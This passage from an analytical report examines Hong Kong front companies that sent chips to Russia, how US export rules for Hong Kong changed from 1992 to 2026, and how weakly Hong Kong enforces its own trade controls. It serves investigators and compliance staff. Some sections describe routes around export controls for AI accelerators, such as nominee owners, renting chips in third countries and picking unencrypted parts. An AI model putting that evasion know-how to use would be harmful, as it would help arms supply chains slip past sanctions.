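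Within months of the Treasury sanctioning Staut, several of the companies moved their shipments to Chipdevice and Leningrad Microwaves, two other Russian buyers that shared owners with Staut. The United States had sanctioned Chipdevice by the end of 2023, but Leningrad Microwaves was still unsanctioned when the article appeared in July 2024. In June 2024 the Treasury sanctioned Chichenev and several of the Hong Kong companies, but not Vinogradov.

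A Times reporter who visited Room 704 that month found nobody there and an advertisement for air conditioning stuck in the door. Chichenev said at his flat that he did not know who was behind the companies and had taken them on as a favour to a friend of a friend in Moscow. He also said that he had made payments to the United States and Taiwan and helped to get chips from there to China. By his own account, then, he took part in the trade, though somebody else may have chosen the customers. Vinogradov did not answer the reporters' questions.

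Krolik and Mozur also write that oligarchs linked to Russia's military industry own four of the companies, but their evidence for this is thinner. Two former directors of a Russian metals conglomerate owned Rikkon and Midicon, two companies at the address, until 2014, when they transferred both to Chichenev and Vinogradov. The former directors may have kept control through the new owners, but the article does not show this.

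A Hong Kong law firm is the secretary of many of the companies, according to the filings. One of its lawyers declined to comment, citing client confidentiality. The appointment does not show that the firm knew about the chips, since a secretary can do its job without seeing invoices.

### An Estonian's company at 111 Bonham Strand

In February 2023 Dmitri Polonski, an Estonian with three convictions at home for smuggling and tax fraud, registered another company, Gustave HK Limited, a few doors away on the seventh floor of 111 Bonham Strand. StateWatch found from the company's filings that he was its only shareholder and director. Gustave described its business as logistics and freight forwarding, and its company secretary was a firm called West Union Global.

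Gustave first shipped small batches of batteries from Lithuania to Kaliningrad, the Russian territory on the Baltic. In November 2024 it sold Russia more than $180,000 worth of processors that are on the Common High Priority List and were made by Adlink, a Taiwanese company. The customs papers listed the importer as ServisKomplekt but gave the tax number of a company dissolved in 2013. StateWatch thinks the real buyer was a newer company of the same name in Yekaterinburg, which advertises poultry-farming equipment but is registered to trade in electronics and software.

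Polonski told an Estonian journalist that he had never heard of Gustave, and asked what computer processors were. He stopped replying when the journalist showed him documents.

As the sole director, Polonski could not also be the company's secretary, but the Companies Ordinance would have let him appoint any individual who ordinarily lives in Hong Kong. StateWatch is therefore only partly right when it explains his need for West Union by saying that every Hong Kong company must appoint "another locally registered firm" as secretary. Formation agents encourage the same misunderstanding. Offshore Company Corp, for example, lists "one secretary company" among the minimum requirements.

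A buyer with one willing friend in Hong Kong can form a company without using a licensed provider. The company must still record its real owners in its own significant controllers register, but no provider has to check who they are. Stricter supervision of secretarial firms would not affect such a company. It would be more useful against owners like Polonski, if he had no such friend.

West Union had other clients who traded with Russia, including Piraclinos, the supposed fertiliser seller whose directors and owners kept changing. StateWatch identifies two of Piraclinos's former directors and owners, both living in Cyprus, as West Union employees. The same firm could therefore provide a client's company secretary and also the people named in public records in place of the client. A licensed provider that does this must still establish who the real owner is, even though its service hides the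 owner from everyone else.

Another client, Skytop Electronics, advertised its electronics trade with Russia and shipped at least $140,000 of sanctioned goods there in 2024. BIS put Skytop on its Unverified List, which means only that BIS could not confirm the company's good faith. StateWatch incorrectly describes the list as one of companies that have broken export rules.

The English version of West Union's website listed a branch in Kyiv. A Russian version, which opened only from Russian internet addresses, listed offices in Moscow and St Petersburg instead. This suggests that the firm wanted Russian customers and did not want others to notice, but it does not establish that West Union knew what Gustave, Piraclinos or Skytop was shipping. StateWatch does not say how many clients the firm had, so it is unclear whether these three were a large share of them. Most of the 176 companies that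 shared a director with Piraclinos had no apparent link to Russian trade.

### What a shared address can prove

Piraclinos, Skytop and Gustave all used the same floor of 111 Bonham Strand. Many Hong Kong companies have to share addresses, so this alone does not incriminate them. Hong Kong has 1.61 million local companies and 7,412 licensed providers, an average of 217 companies per provider. The true average is probably lower, because many companies have their own premises or use an unlicensed secretary, but a large provider can have far more clients than a small one.

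Some providers will have several front companies among their clients by chance. Suppose that fronts choose their providers at random and that one registered company in a thousand is a front. That would be almost eight times as many fronts as Bickett counted in his month of Russian data. Under these assumptions, the probability that a provider with *n* clients has at least one front is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The table gives this probability for three sizes of provider.

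| Clients | At least one front | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 217 | 20% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% | 8% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 80% | 58% |

Three fronts at one address would be a remarkable coincidence for an average provider but not for a very large one. Even if a provider has three fronts among 1,000 clients, the other 997 may have done nothing wrong, and the address doesn't distinguish them from the fronts. This is a problem for chip distributors screening customers, and it has grown since 2024, when BIS began adding some addresses to the Entity List without company names.

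Front companies probably do not choose their addresses at random. Bickett writes that sanctions evaders often return to the same service providers when they set up new companies, and a provider that advertises in Russian will attract people who trade with Russia. A suspect address is therefore a reasonable place for an investigator to start. But a provider's choice of market can also bring unconnected clients to the same address, which is the likelier explanation for the three companies at 111 Bonham Strand. Gustave had a different owner on paper from Piraclinos, and StateWatch names a different Russian customer for each.

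An empty office is weaker evidence of a front company than it seems. The Standard's *Illicit chip flows to Russia seen slowing* reports that Reuters reporters visited the addresses of companies named in Russian customs records and found shuttered offices near the Kwai Chung container port. Align Trading's address was a mouldy room stacked with hundreds of letters from the Companies Registry. Customs records name Align as the sender of two $1 million shipments of French chips for communications and defence systems, labelled as microprocessors, according to Silicon UK's *US Cracks Down On Tech Shipments To Russia*. Malachor Electronics, which sent Nvidia parts to Russia, used the address of a company secretarial firm.

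The room is good evidence that Align did not run a chip business from there, but the case against the company depends on the customs records. Neglected companies are common in Hong Kong, so the room does little to show smuggling. The Audit Commission counted 198,011 companies that failed to deliver an annual return in 2024, including 77,017 that had not delivered one for at least five years.

A link that a provider's ordinary clients would not share, such as the same real owner, is much stronger evidence that two companies are connected than a shared address is. A shared director may not be such a link if the director is a nominee who sits on 176 boards. Bickett found two Hong Kong companies seeking deals with an Iranian oil company. They shared a director and a secretary, which a single provider could have supplied to both companies. They also had the same two shareholders, which is less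 likely to be a coincidence unless those shareholders were nominees too.

A shared phone number, website registration or customer can help in the same way. Timing may be stronger evidence, because unrelated companies have little reason to switch from one Russian buyer to another in the same few months. The companies at Room 704 meet most of these tests. Two men controlled them, several sold to Staut, and several switched to selling to Staut's sister companies after the sanctions. This evidence would be nearly as strong without the shared address.

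StateWatch's *At least $200m worth of microchips, military and dual-use equipment* makes a similar case about Woeroon Electronic Sourcing, a Hong Kong trader with an affiliate in Shenzhen. The two made more than 25,000 shipments to Russia between 2022 and 2024, worth $27.9 million, or about $1,100 per shipment. StateWatch describes them as part of a network of legally separate companies that share addresses and directors. The shared directors are a reason to check whether the network's other companies also traded with Russia, but confirming it would require each company's own customs records.

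## How United States export law treats Hong Kong, before and after 2020

Until 2020, United States export law treated Hong Kong separately from mainland China and applied looser licensing rules to it. The United States withdrew that treatment between June and December 2020. A supplier now generally needs a licence to sell to Hong Kong whenever it would need one for the same sale to mainland China.

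### Separate treatment from 1992

The *United States-Hong Kong Policy Act of 1992* provided that American laws would continue to apply to Hong Kong in the same way after Britain returned the city to China in July 1997. Congress declared that the United States should treat Hong Kong as fully autonomous from China in economic and trade matters. It also supported the city's access to technology restricted by COCOM, the committee through which Western governments kept sensitive goods from communist countries during the Cold War.

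Congress let Hong Kong keep its access to sensitive technology only while the United States was satisfied that the city protected that technology from improper use or export. Section 202 of the Act let the President suspend separate treatment under any particular law if he decided that Hong Kong was no longer autonomous enough to justify it. He could restore separate treatment if the city regained its autonomy.

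Hong Kong initially had a good reputation for enforcing export controls. According to the Carnegie Endowment article, COCOM's members recognised it in 1992 as a "cooperating country" with an effective licensing and enforcement system. In 1997 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, praised the city's help with investigations and seizures.

Separate treatment worked mainly through two parts of the EAR. One is the Commerce Country Chart, where Hong Kong had its own row. The chart has a row for each destination and a column for each reason BIS controls goods, such as national security or missile technology. To see whether it needs a licence, a supplier finds the chip's entry on the Commerce Control List, notes the reasons for control, and checks those columns in the destination's row.

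The EAR also sort destinations into country groups, which largely determine the licence exceptions a supplier can use. Hong Kong was in groups A:6 and B. China was in four parts of Group D, including D:1, for national security concerns, and D:5, for countries under an American arms embargo. A supplier could therefore send some goods to Hong Kong without a licence even though the same goods needed one for the mainland. It could also use exceptions, such as one for low-value shipments, that were not available for exports to the mainland.

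The looser rules for Hong Kong never covered goods that the supplier knew were bound for Shenzhen. BIS reminded exporters of this on its web page *Hong Kong*, which dates from the last weeks when the territory was treated separately from mainland China. A Hong Kong front company could still exploit the looser rules by posing as the final customer.

### Proof of Hong Kong's own licences

BIS was worried about diversion well before 2020. In January 2017 it published a rule that made suppliers of certain sensitive goods obtain proof that the shipment complied with Hong Kong's own licensing law. Traders sometimes used Hong Kong to pass American-controlled goods to the mainland without the required licence, according to an article on the legal website Mondaq.

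The rule is still in force, according to *Hong Kong import and export licenses* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. It covers goods that BIS controls for national security, missile technology, chemical and biological weapons, or some nuclear reasons. A supplier with a BIS licence to send these goods to Hong Kong cannot use it until it has either a copy of the customer's Hong Kong import licence or a written statement from the Hong Kong government that the goods need no import licence. The statement can be a general one to the public. A company re-exporting the goods from Hong Kong under a BIS licence needs the equivalent export document.

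*New Requirements for Exports and Reexports to and from Hong Kong*, a client note from the law firm Akin Gump, points out that the rule added no licensing burden for companies that already obeyed Hong Kong law. Other companies now had to obey Hong Kong law to comply with American law. A front company buying a specialised chip had to describe the goods to Hong Kong officials as well as to its supplier, so an investigator could compare the two descriptions. A common microcontroller is not controlled for any of the listed reasons, so its buyer needed no such papers.

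### From May to July 2020

On 21 May 2020 China's legislature announced that it would consider a national security law for Hong Kong. On 27 May the US Secretary of State certified to Congress that the city no longer warranted the treatment it had received before the handover, but the certification did not itself change any export rule.

On 30 June, BIS announced on its website that it was suspending licence exceptions for Hong Kong in cases where exporters could not use them for the mainland. The formal version, BIS's *Revision to the Export Administration Regulations* (2020), followed on 31 July and listed 13 exceptions, including those for low-value shipments, temporary exports and replacement parts. The EAR already allowed BIS to suspend any licence exception without notice, so it did not have to wait for the President.

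Goods already on the dock or on their way by 30 June could continue to Hong Kong. The EAR treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, so companies that shared it with Hong Kong employees needed a licence and had until 28 August to get one.

Hong Kong still had its own row on the country chart. As US Trade Monitor's *A First Step* (2020) noted, the suspension did not change the chart, so goods that had not needed a licence for export to Hong Kong still did not need one.

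On 14 July, President Donald Trump (2020) determined in *The President's Executive Order on Hong Kong Normalization* (Executive Order 13936) that Hong Kong was no longer autonomous enough to justify treating it differently from China. He used Section 202 to suspend separate treatment under six laws or parts of laws, including the Export Control Reform Act, the legal basis for the EAR. The order also dealt with passports, extradition, police training and student exchanges. It required agencies to start changing their rules within 15 days, and to revoke the licence exceptions that BIS had suspended two weeks before.

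BIS justified its changes by citing the risk that sensitive technology would reach unauthorised users in the mainland, Iran or North Korea. It said it could no longer distinguish between exporting controlled goods to Hong Kong and to the mainland. But it published no figures on diversion through the city with either its July or its December rule. The steps also came within weeks of the security law, so they look more like a judgement about Hong Kong's autonomy than a response to a measured rise in smuggling.

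### The rule of 23 December 2020

BIS's *Removal of Hong Kong as a Separate Destination* (2020) completed the change by deleting Hong Kong's row from the country chart, so suppliers now use China's row.

| Subject | Hong Kong before the rule | Hong Kong after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Country chart | Own row | China's row |
| Country groups | A:6 and B | China's: D:1, D:3, D:4 and D:5 |
| Licence exception for fast computers | Tier 1 | Tier 3, with China |
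| Military end-use rules for China | Did not apply | Apply |
| Entity List and Unverified List | Names under "Hong Kong" | Names under "China" |
| End-user statement from the Chinese government | Not required | Still not required |
| Destination on US export filings | Hong Kong | Still Hong Kong |

For sellers of ordinary chips, the most relevant change was the extension of the military end-use rules to Hong Kong. Under these rules, some goods that can otherwise go to China freely need a licence if the supplier knows they are for a military use or customer. The extension closed a gap, but only for suppliers who know who the customer is. Trader A's signed statement about air conditioners in Dongguan is meant to keep its supplier from finding out.

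Merging the lists made little practical difference because Hong Kong companies on the Entity List were already subject to licence requirements under their old heading. Placing Hong Kong in group D:1 also widened the licence requirements for goods made abroad with American technology.

BIS still treats Hong Kong differently from the mainland in some ways because Hong Kong runs its own customs service and export controls. A supplier applying for a licence to ship to the mainland may need an end-user statement issued by the Chinese government. BIS does not require one for Hong Kong, though it can ask for supporting documents in individual cases. BIS also kept the 2017 rule on Hong Kong licences. Hong Kong companies can now apply to become "validated end users", vetted customers who can receive certain goods without a separate licence for each order, though a shell company would have little reason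 to invite the vetting.

BIS evidently expected that few sales to Hong Kong would need a licence for the first time under the rule. It estimated that the rule would add four hours a year to the paperwork of all licence applicants combined. At its figure of 42.5 minutes per application, that is about six extra applications, on top of roughly 45,000 from all exporters. The number is low partly because the July rule had already withdrawn the licence exceptions.

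### Two chips sold to the same trader

BIS's *New China/Hong Kong Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2021) advises exporters to check the rules for China to find out whether products that had never needed a licence for Hong Kong now require one. If a product needs a licence for China and no exception applies, it also needs one for Hong Kong.

The table shows the results of that test for two chips. The buyer is an unlisted Hong Kong trader with a believable civilian use for the goods, and the supplier has no reason to suspect otherwise. The accelerator is a leading Nvidia model for each date: the V100 in 2019, the A100 in 2021, the H100 in 2023 and the H200 in 2026.

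| Date of sale | AI accelerator | Common microcontroller |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No licence | No licence |
| 2021 | No licence | No licence |
| 2023 | Licence required; BIS presumes refusal | No licence |
| December 2026 | Licence required; BIS decides case by case if the H200 ships from the US, and presumes refusal if it ships from elsewhere | No licence |

Most cheap microcontrollers fall either into a lightly controlled class called 3A991 or into EAR99, the residual class for goods without their own entry. BIS controls 3A991 chips mainly for anti-terrorism reasons, and its country chart doesn't require a licence for China on those grounds. These microcontrollers could therefore still go to Hong Kong without a licence after 2020, as they could to Shenzhen. BIS's current guidance, *Hong Kong export controls*, still refers to goods sent to the city under the designation "No License Required".

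The accelerator needed no licence in 2019 or 2021 because the thresholds were not introduced until October 2022. Until then, suppliers sold such chips openly on the mainland. These entries apply to a single chip. A server containing several accelerators could have been subject to separate limits on fast computers, and Hong Kong's move from Tier 1 to Tier 3 might have affected whether it needed a licence.

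The treatment of common chips and accelerators did not change between 2019 and 2021, so Hong Kong's loss of special status did not in itself hinder trade in either. Buyers of common chips had never depended on that status. The loss began to affect accelerators in 2022, when BIS restricted them for China and the restriction automatically covered Hong Kong.

Even for accelerators, the 2020 change may have mattered less than it seems, because BIS could have restricted sales to Hong Kong by name. BIS does this in its chip rules for Macau, a neighbouring Chinese territory that is not in group D:5. The difference between the two trades comes mainly from how BIS classifies the chips.

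The 2020 change mattered more for specialised electronics that already needed a licence for the mainland. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Hong Kong and Taiwan are on Diverging Paths as U.S. Export Markets* (2022), an article by a company that sells courses to exporters, lists class 3A001 electronic components among the largest licensed exports to Hong Kong by value. That class includes some fast signal converters and radiation-resistant chips. Before the change, a front company could have bought some of these for a mainland customer on looser terms than the customer could have got directly.

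Whether the supplier needs a licence also depends on what it knows. It needs one for the microcontroller if it knows that the chip is going to Russia or Iran, or that a party to the sale, or its address, is on the Entity List. BIS expects suppliers to resolve any warning signs before shipping and warns them not to ignore suspicious information.

Several of these signs match the invented Trader A. BIS treats exports to secretarial firms as a diversion risk. It also warns that if a supposed Hong Kong buyer asks for delivery to a logistics company, the goods are probably going somewhere else. Another sign is a buyer's refusal to produce an order from its own customer. A government official reviews accelerator sales before the goods move, but the supplier's own staff decide whether a $100,000 order for common chips looks wrong.

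### Exports after the change

Shipments to Hong Kong under a BIS licence exception fell by 17.4% between 2020 and 2021, according to a Commerce Department figure cited in the Carnegie Endowment article. One would expect a fall after BIS suspended 13 exceptions. But total American exports to Hong Kong rose by more than 25% in 2021, which the Export Compliance Training Institute attributes to recovery from the pandemic. If both figures measure value, the share of exports that used an exception fell by about a third.

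BIS suspended the exceptions halfway through 2020, so a comparison with 2019 instead of 2020 might show a larger fall. The figure also does not show what happened to the missing shipments. Suppliers may have obtained licences for the same goods, lost the sales, or supplied the customers from another country.

The count is even weaker as evidence about smuggling, because it covers only shipments that exporters openly declared under a licence exception. It excludes common microcontrollers, which do not need an exception. It also excludes most other goods, since 98.6% of American exports to Hong Kong in 2020 did not require a BIS licence, according to BIS data cited by the Export Compliance Training Institute. That percentage also leaves out re-exports, such as a Taiwanese distributor's sales to Hong Kong.

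Licence statistics would be a better guide, but they don't allow a direct comparison of Hong Kong before and after 2020. *BIS Best Data Practices Part 2*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that BIS began merging Hong Kong's licensing figures with China's in 2021. The earlier figures show that BIS's refusals for Hong Kong rose from three in 2016 to 50 in 2020. Without the number of applications, it is impossible to tell how much of this rise came from stricter decisions.

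Hong Kong sent $400 million of chips to Russia in 2022, double the previous year's figure, according to the Carnegie Endowment article, although the city had lost its special status two years before. The increase is consistent with the finding that the loss of status barely affected the supply of ordinary chips to Hong Kong. It does not show that the loss had no effect, because war and sanctions elsewhere drove the increase.

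### The headquarters test

Some of BIS's rules on AI chips depend on where a customer has its headquarters as well as where the goods are going. Under the January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), BIS presumes it will refuse a licence to send these chips to a company outside China if the company or its parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. For export-control purposes, Hong Kong counts as part of China, which is in D:5.

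If Trader A opened a branch in Tokyo and ordered H200s for a data centre there, BIS would presume that it should refuse a licence, because the branch's company is headquartered in Hong Kong. Forming a Japanese subsidiary instead would not help, because its parent would still be in Hong Kong. The result would be the same even if Trader A's owners were lifelong Hong Kong residents with no mainland business.

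Under the test, the Tokyo branch faces a stricter policy than a customer in Hong Kong itself, because an application to send the same H200s from the United States to a data centre in Hong Kong can get case-by-case review.

The headquarters test is easier to apply to an honest multinational than to a front company. A mainland buyer can ask a nominee in Tokyo to set up a company with no Chinese parent on paper, and the supplier may have no way to find the real owner. BIS's Affiliates Rule of 2025 covered companies owned by parties on its lists, whereas the headquarters test applies whether or not a party is listed.

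### Buying an H200 lawfully

The January 2026 rule made it possible for buyers in Hong Kong to obtain some accelerators that BIS had previously presumed it would refuse to license. It covers Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips, if they were already on sale in the United States. A chip must have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the values it processes. By Nvidia's published speeds, the H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, while the newer B300 is well over the limit.

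The supplier has to meet several conditions before BIS will consider the application case by case:

- The United States must have enough of the chip, and the sale must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- Total shipments of the model to China and Macau must not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from the shipment in the United States.
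- The recipient must have security measures and check its own customers, and the supplier must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

BIS reviews license applications case by case only for exports from the United States. It still presumes it will refuse applications for shipments to Hong Kong from any other country, including Taiwan, where Nvidia's manufacturer makes the chips. An H200 would therefore have to go to the United States for testing before it could lawfully go to Hong Kong.

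Trader A could hardly get through this process, because a trading company with a rented address has no data centre to describe. It would have to name the chips' real destination or get an operator with a genuine facility to put its own name to a false application. BIS expected the rule to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year, compared with the six or so it had expected from the removal of Hong Kong as a destination.

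### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until November 2026, a smuggler could avoid the licence requirement for Hong Kong by naming a buyer in Malaysia. The supplier could ship an accelerator to a Malaysian company without a licence if the company had no Chinese parent and the supplier had no reason to suspect diversion. BIS has changed this with an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments.

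According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. BIS cited the risk of diversion. Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent can qualify for an exclusion, but the supplier must report those sales. In the invented example, the agent buying for a data centre in Shenzhen would now have to find a named buyer in another country, make up an American parent company, or persuade BIS to approve the sale.

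The rule also restricts remote access, in which a customer uses chips in a distant data centre over the internet. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power in this way was outside the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014. A mainland developer could therefore rent accelerators in Malaysia that it could not have imported. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions on the chips themselves.

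A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s in 95 eight-chip servers. BIS applies the headquarters test here too, so a tenant headquartered in Hong Kong counts as Chinese wherever the data centre is. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The requirement also applies if an operator later transfers the chips or starts using them for Chinese customers above the threshold.

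Operators that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements open to challenge, and advises companies to comment on how the agency adds up computing power across sites. A customer that spread its work among unconnected data centres might stay below the threshold at each.

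The restriction on renting creates a new use for front companies. A company with an apparently foreign owner could rent accelerators for a mainland developer and pay from a Hong Kong bank account. It would receive no cargo and make no customs declaration, so the records that exposed the Bonham Strand traders would not exist. An investigator would have to rely on the operator's customer files, payments and network logs.

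## What Hong Kong's government enforces, and how rival ports compare

American export rules apply to a Hong Kong trader's sales, but American officers cannot search a warehouse in Kwai Chung. Hong Kong's customs officers, who can, enforce Hong Kong law. Trader A's risk in Hong Kong therefore depends on the city's control list and sanctions law, which differ considerably from the American ones.

### The strategic trade law

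Hong Kong calls weapons and sensitive dual-use goods "strategic commodities". Under the Import and Export Ordinance and its regulations, a company needs one licence to bring a listed item into the city and another to send it out, whichever country it comes from or goes to. According to the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system is meant to keep traders from using the city to spread weapons of mass destruction and to preserve the city's access to advanced technology.

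The department issues the licences, and the Customs and Excise Department enforces the law. Each export shipment needs its own licence, which is free and valid for three months. The licensing office normally decides a simple case within two and a half working days. It considers the risk of diversion, whether the goods suit the declared use, and whether it has any concerns about the parties.

The regulations have four schedules. Schedule 1 lists munitions and dual-use goods, including some fast chips and powerful computers. Schedule 2 names especially sensitive items that need a licence even in transit. Other listed goods need no licence in transit if they stay on the same ship or aircraft, according to the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department, but cargo that changes planes counts as both an import and an export. Schedules 3 and 4 cover goods of any kind that the trader knows or suspects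 are for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for missiles that can deliver them.

Hong Kong closely follows the lists of international control regimes. The main one for chips is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on which arms and dual-use goods to control. Because the group decides by consensus and Russia is a member, it is unlikely to adopt controls aimed at Russia.

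The end-use rule is limited to weapons of mass destruction, so an unlisted microcontroller for an ordinary attack drone falls outside it, even if the exporter knows where the chip is going. A microcontroller for a Russian missile that can carry a nuclear warhead could fall within it, but customs would have to show that the trader had grounds for suspicion. The American military end-use rules also cover conventional weapons.

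The licensing law also covers only physical goods that enter or leave Hong Kong. If Trader B pays for servers that fly from Taiwan to Malaysia and on to Shenzhen, it imports and exports nothing in Hong Kong. A separate 1997 ordinance forbids services that assist weapons programmes anywhere in the world, but only programmes for weapons of mass destruction. A company that brokers AI accelerators without moving them through Hong Kong can therefore stay outside the strategic trade law.

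### Whether a microcontroller or an accelerator needs a licence

A common microcontroller probably needs no Hong Kong import or export licence. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Commonly Not-Controlled Integrated Circuits, Electronic Components and Equipment* (2025) does not name microcontrollers, but it exempts similar parts, including standard logic chips, most memory, and Intel and AMD processors at any clock speed. It also exempts field-programmable chips below certain limits on connections and data rate.

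The exemptions exclude some chips that matter to weapons makers. A processor is not exempt if its maker rates it for temperatures below -55°C, above 125°C, or across the whole range between them. Radiation-hardened chips and chips with strong encryption can also need a licence. Many newer microcontrollers encrypt data, so a careful trader would ask the department to classify the part, which normally takes two working days. Trader A could avoid this step by ordering a model without encryption.

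AI accelerators are harder to classify. Hong Kong's list has no equivalent of the American threshold based on total processing performance. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Category 4—Computers* requires a licence for a computer whose "adjusted peak performance" exceeds 70 weighted teraflops. A teraflop is a trillion arithmetic operations a second. The measure counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, then multiplies the total by 0.9 for processors that meet its definition of a vector processor and by 0.3 for others. AI models mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, unlike scientific simulations, which need 64-bit numbers.

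The table applies the formula to Nvidia's published speeds, with the higher weight of 0.9. The assumption is that eight chips in a server count as one computer, which the rules require if the chips work simultaneously and share memory.

| Accelerator | 64-bit speed per chip | Score for one chip | Score for an eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 67 teraflops | 60 | 482 |
| B300 | About 1.3 teraflops | About 1 | About 9 |

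On these figures, an H200 server is well above the threshold of 70, and a single H200 is just below it. A B300 server is far below the threshold because Nvidia gave the B300 very little 64-bit capacity, even though it is the better AI chip. The American rules, by contrast, would stop the B300 before the H200.

Encryption could still make a B300 server a controlled item. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Commonly Not-Controlled Computers, Computer Related Equipment and Software* exempts graphics accelerators of any drawing speed, but only if their encryption keys are no longer than 56 bits. Modern encryption uses much longer keys. Complete computers have some further exemptions, such as when the encryption is used only to administer the machine. Conventus Law's *Importing computers from overseas can be a criminal offence* (2018) warned that companies had unwittingly broken the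 law by importing servers without a licence.

### Licences, inspections and fines

Hong Kong's Trade and Industry Department issued 186,653 strategic commodities licences in 2025, down from 208,000 in 2024, according to the government budget document *Head 181 — Trade and Industry Department*. That is more than 500 a day, so the system handles a lot of lawful trade. The figures do not show how many licences covered chips or how many applications the department refused.

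Hong Kong Customs checked 3,934 licences in 2025, about one in 47 of those issued that year, and examined 113,818 packages. Its officers can enter a trader's premises at any time, open sealed containers and inspect the books, according to the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Enforcement*. They also check whether importers have used licensed goods as declared.

A trader who moves listed goods without a licence risks a fine of up to HK$500,000 (about $64,000) and up to two years in prison in a magistrates' court. A higher court can impose an unlimited fine and up to seven years in prison. Actual penalties are far lower. In 2025 the average fine was about HK$18,300 per case, and the year's fines totalled roughly $40,000, half the profit on the invented microcontroller order.

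| Year | Investigations | Cases prosecuted | Companies and people prosecuted | Total fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Not given | Not given | 59 | HK$940,000 |
| 2023 | 232 | 32 | Not given | HK$430,000 |
| 2024 | 363 | 33 | 37 | HK$234,000 |
| 2025 | 453 | 17 | 20 | HK$310,500 |

The 2018 figures come from *Commerce and Industry*, a chapter of the Hong Kong government's yearbook. The number of defendants in 2024 comes from a later yearbook chapter, *Commerce and Economic Development*.

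Hong Kong Customs completed 232 investigations in 2023 and almost twice as many in 2025, while prosecutions fell by nearly half. The fine per defendant was about HK$16,000 in both 2018 and 2025, so total fines dropped because there were fewer prosecutions, not because sentences were lighter. Customs may have become less willing to prosecute, or traders may have learned the rules. The totals don't show which, and Customs had more cases in 2024 than in 2023 but collected far less in fines.

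Customs also publishes a selection of more than 50 past cases since 2010. Most involve chips bound for the mainland, often controlled because of their encryption. The largest fine was HK$602,100 in 2015, for exporting 779,000 integrated circuits, or about 77 Hong Kong cents a chip. In November 2024 a logistics company paid HK$36,000 for sending 241 radar transistors to the mainland. The selection includes no prison sentences, and neither Russia nor Iran appears as a destination. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Prosecution Statistics* for the second half of 2024 list Australia, the mainland and Turkey as the destinations in export cases.

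Losing the goods can cost more than the fine. Two logistics companies that tried to move 152,460 chips from Singapore to the mainland in 2016 paid a total of HK$140,000 in fines, but the court also confiscated the chips, worth almost HK$10 million. Forfeiture is a deterrent for someone moving accelerators, but it gives little protection against exports of ordinary microcontrollers because they need no licence.

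Smugglers who hide goods from customs face harsher treatment. Hong Kong Customs' *Examination of Estimates of Expenditure 2026-27* reports 114 smuggling cases at the land border in 2025, with seizures worth HK$153 million and prison terms of up to two years. Most of the seized goods were electronics. These cases involve cargo left off the manifest, whether or not it needed a strategic licence.

Customs can also catch chips in bulk. *Hong Kong customs makes record HK$1.5 billion seizure of smuggled goods*, by Lo, describes 15 shipping containers bound for the mainland via Singapore, containing HK$1.2 billion of new integrated circuits. The smugglers stood to avoid more than HK$600 million in tariffs. Officers can probably find other such shipments, but they need an offence under Hong Kong law to act, and truthfully declaring microcontrollers bound for Moscow is not one.

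### Sanctions from the United Nations only

Hong Kong enforces United Nations Security Council sanctions, but not those imposed by individual countries or the European Union. StateWatch explains that the city applies UN sanctions through a local ordinance when mainland China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs instructs it to.

The UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, has imposed no trade sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine. A Hong Kong company that sells unlisted chips to a Russian arms maker may break American law and face American sanctions, but it breaks no sanctions law in Hong Kong.

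The position on Iran is less clear. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions that the Security Council had lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal, but China and Russia reject the move as invalid. Since Hong Kong waits for instructions from Beijing, the restored sanctions would bind its traders only if the Chinese foreign ministry passed them on.

A Hong Kong government spokesman said in October 2022 that the city does not implement other jurisdictions' unilateral sanctions and has no "legal authority" to act on them (*Government spokesman responds to media enquiries*, 2022). The statement came after the superyacht Nord, which is linked to Alexey Mordashov, a Russian steel tycoon under American sanctions, arrived in the harbour.

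Chief Executive John Lee repeated the point two days later. "We cannot do and will not do anything that has no legal basis," he said of the yacht, according to *CE says he laughs off "barbaric" US sanctions* (2022), from Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK. He used "barbaric" and "laugh off" for American sanctions on Hong Kong officials, including him. DW's *Hong Kong 'laughs off' US request to seize Russian yacht* (2022) applied "laughs off" to the yacht request in its headline, which makes his answer on Russia sound more mocking than it was.

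In August 2024, Bickett and Shannon Van Sant accused Hong Kong in the Washington Post of helping sanctioned states. In the government's reply (Hong Kong government, 2024), Algernon Yau, the commerce secretary, accused them of deliberately confusing UN sanctions, which the city must enforce, with American ones, which it doesn't have to. He said that the Companies Registry inspects suspicious companies and their service providers, and that no ship on the UN's sanctions list had entered Hong Kong waters in three years.

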